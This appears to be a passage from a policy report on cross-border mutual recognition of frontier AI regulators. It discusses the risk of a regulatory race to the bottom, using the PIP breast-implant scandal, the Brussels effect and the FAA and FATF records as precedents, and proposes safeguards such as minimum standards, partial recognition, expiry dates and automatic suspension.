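| Regulatory markets | Nobody, but governments audit private regulators | The private regulators' results | A private regulator could lose its licence | Expertise the state lacks |
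| AI adequacy (2023 version) | Nobody | The developer's self-assessment | Depends on the code of practice | Common rules and easier trade |
| UK bill | British authorities | What the foreign regulator provides | Britain acts directly in an emergency | Less duplicate work |
| UK–EU links | Each side judges the other's tests | Shared methods and results, except sensitive ones | Either side stops relying on the other | Access to scarce specialists |
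| Accredited certification | Nobody, but accreditation bodies check certifiers | The certifiers' files | A certifier could lose its accreditation | One certificate for several markets |

### Choosing the laxest regime

Suppose B recognises two foreign regimes, A and a new country, D. B's own audit misses 10% of models with serious defects, A's misses 20% and D's misses 60%. Without recognition, at most 100 of every 1,000 defective models would get past B's audit. With recognition, 200 would reach B if their developers stayed under A's supervision, and 600 if they chose D's. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why critics say that the weakest member sets the minimum standard for everyone.

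By the same arithmetic, if D accepted A's approvals in place of its own audits, 200 defective models would reach people in D instead of 600. Recognition lowers protection in a country that relies on a weaker regulator than its own and raises it in one that relies on a stronger regulator.

D may also have a reason to stay lax, because it would gain from hosting Larch while most of the harm fell abroad. If A's regulator then lost developers to D, ministers in A might press the regulator to be more lenient too.

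Whether Larch could choose D depends on how "home state" is defined. Moving hundreds of engineers and several data centres would be slow and expensive, but registering a company abroad can take days. In shipping, the country of registration is chiefly responsible for enforcing safety rules on board, and many owners, wherever they are based, register their ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands. In a regulatory market Larch would not have to move at all, because it could hire another licensed private regulator.

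### The choice of certifier and the PIP implants

The EU has long let medical device makers hire a notified body in any member state and sell across the EU with that body's certificate. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose a German body, TÜV Rheinland, for its silicone breast implants.

PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It never ordered tests of the implants or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the fraud from TÜV Rheinland, which announced its visits in advance. French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then at least 300,000 women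 in about 65 countries had the implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier, or notified body, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take the necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. TÜV Rheinland's approach was therefore not obviously outside the rules at the time, and other notified bodies could legally have checked just as little.

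There is no clear evidence that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it was lenient. The case is better evidence that one weak check can leave people unprotected in every country that accepts the certificate. In 2000, the FDA separately inspected PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and warned it about serious breaches of manufacturing rules. The inspection concerned a different kind of implant and did not uncover the industrial silicone, but a European authority that had followed up the warning would have had good reason to look harder at PIP.

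A 2012 experiment by the British Medical Journal and the Daily Telegraph gives more direct evidence about shopping for a certifier. Journalists invented a hip implant that resembled a model already withdrawn as dangerous, and approached notified bodies about approving it. One in the Czech Republic raised no serious objection to the design. The journalists were looking for a lenient certifier, so the experiment is weak evidence about the average one. But a manufacturer with a bad product could have made the same search and would have needed only one willing certifier.

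After the PIP scandal, the EU sent teams from the Commission and other member states to assess notified bodies. It required unannounced audits, and a new law in 2017 set stricter conditions for notified bodies. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 in about five years. Manufacturers then faced long queues, and in 2023 EU lawmakers extended the deadline for moving older devices to the new rules. An AI scheme that removed its weakest checkers could face a worse shortage, because AI has far fewer checkers.

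### Can a large market pull rules up?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that wants European customers may apply the EU's rules everywhere because running one version of its product is cheaper than running two. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because their own companies already follow them.

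Data protection is the usual example. Trager and colleagues write that the GDPR has influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries, and name Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the companies that adopted the EU's approach. That probably overstates the GDPR's own effect, since many countries had data protection laws long before it took effect in 2018. Microsoft offered the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide, but Facebook, according to Reuters, moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America out of the law's reach by changing which Facebook company they had a contract with.

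The prospect of an adequacy decision had a clearer effect on some governments. South Korea's talks with the Commission had stalled over the independence and powers of its data protection authority. South Korea strengthened the authority by law in 2020, and the Commission granted the adequacy decision the next year. Japan also changed its rules to win recognition, but it gave some of the extra protections to data from Europe and not to Japanese people's own data.

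Those reforms happened because the EU was offering recognition. Without that offer, Microsoft might still have changed its products, but South Korea would have had less reason to strengthen its regulator. The incentive is strongest before the decision, when the foreign government has most to gain. Afterwards it lasts only if the government believes it could lose its status, and the EU has seldom made that likely.

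Aviation offers a closer test of whether market access can improve a home regulator. The FAA assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards, and limits flights by airlines from countries that fail. In January 2014 it downgraded India, which barred Indian airlines from adding new services to the United States. India hired dozens of inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

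The FATF's record shows that laws improve more easily than enforcement. The FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was put on the "grey list". In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed met its technical requirements, up from 36% a decade earlier, but many were still struggling to put their rules into practice. A country could similarly pass a good AI safety law to win recognition and then rarely enforce it against its own developers.

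The evidence from AI is still thin. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI Act would influence companies and governments abroad. CSIS has since found that frontier AI bills in several American states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, share their main priorities with international approaches, which it describes as a "complex coevolution" rather than simple copying. Several developers had published safety frameworks before the EU requested them in its code of practice, so the EU may have been codifying what the industry was already doing.

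AI companies can also keep a product out of a strict market. In 2024, after complaining that Europe's rules were unpredictable, Meta published models that could process images, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. When a company can separate its markets this way, strict rules in B do not protect anyone in D. They may also come under attack in B, where customers will ask why they cannot have the product.

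A large market can raise another country's standards when its officials check the foreign regulator and are willing to act on what they find. It has much less effect when developers can leave the market or when officials check only the written law. A race to the bottom is more likely when developers choose their own checkers and nobody repeats the checkers' work. Regulatory markets and accredited certification carry the greater risk of such a race, while jurisdictional certification could raise or lower standards, depending on how willing members were to fail a powerful state.

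### How to stop the floor from falling

A scheme can set minimum content that every recognised regime must include, such as the power to stop a release, tests of the model with its safeguards off, and prompt incident reports to other members. Agreeing on the details will be hard. Trager and colleagues give an example threshold of 10²⁴ computing operations, the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and a main US House bill starts at 10²⁶. A scheme that adopted the highest of these thresholds would leave out models that the EU already regulates. CERRE also warns that a technical threshold fixed in law can quickly become obsolete.

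Members will probably settle on a minimum close to what the least ambitious of them already does. That is acceptable if each member can require more. For example, a member could sign up to the common list and still require its own power-grid test.

The list should also define the home state. A scheme could treat Larch as based wherever most of its safety staff and computing are, and refuse to recognise a regulator that has no real access to either. Larch would then gain nothing by registering in D.

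Under partial recognition, as in EU financial equivalence, B could accept only part of D's oversight, such as its inspections of data centres, and test the models itself. The British proposal to keep emergency powers has a similar purpose. Partial recognition is more complex, because Larch would need to know which duties it still owed to B, and each exception would reduce the saving.

Shipping uses a more flexible version, in which the host varies its checks according to the home state's record. Port authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships under a shared system that considers the record of ships with the same flag. A high-risk ship is due for inspection every five or six months, while a low-risk one can go two or three years. B could re-run a few of A's tests each year and many more of D's, then re-run fewer of D's as its results proved reliable. This would reward D for improving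 even after recognition.

An expiry date restores some of the pressure on a country to maintain its standards, which fades once it has been recognised. The EU reviews its data adequacy decisions at least every four years, which is probably too long for frontier AI. But a two-year limit would take a lot of staff time. If B recognised five regimes and each review occupied four officials for six months, B would need five officials working full-time on reviews. C's small regulator could not do that, but it could share the reviews with other hosts.

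**Automatic suspension.** Governments hesitate to withdraw recognition from an important ally, so a scheme can set the triggers in advance. Recognition might stop if A's government forbade Larch to show audit evidence to B, if A's regulator lost its power to halt a release, or if A failed to report a serious incident on time. The American law on Chinese auditors worked partly because a ban would follow a fixed number of years of obstruction. The stronger form of jurisdictional certification similarly makes enforcement the default.

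An automatic rule can also be too blunt. If a late report from A immediately shut all of A's models out of B, hospitals and businesses in B would suffer first, and ministers would look for a way to argue that the report was on time. A better rule would suspend recognition only for new releases and only for the duty that A had breached. Larch's existing models would stay on sale unless B found a danger, and its next model would need an audit by B. That penalty is small enough for B to apply, but it would still give Larch a reason to press A's government to correct the breach.
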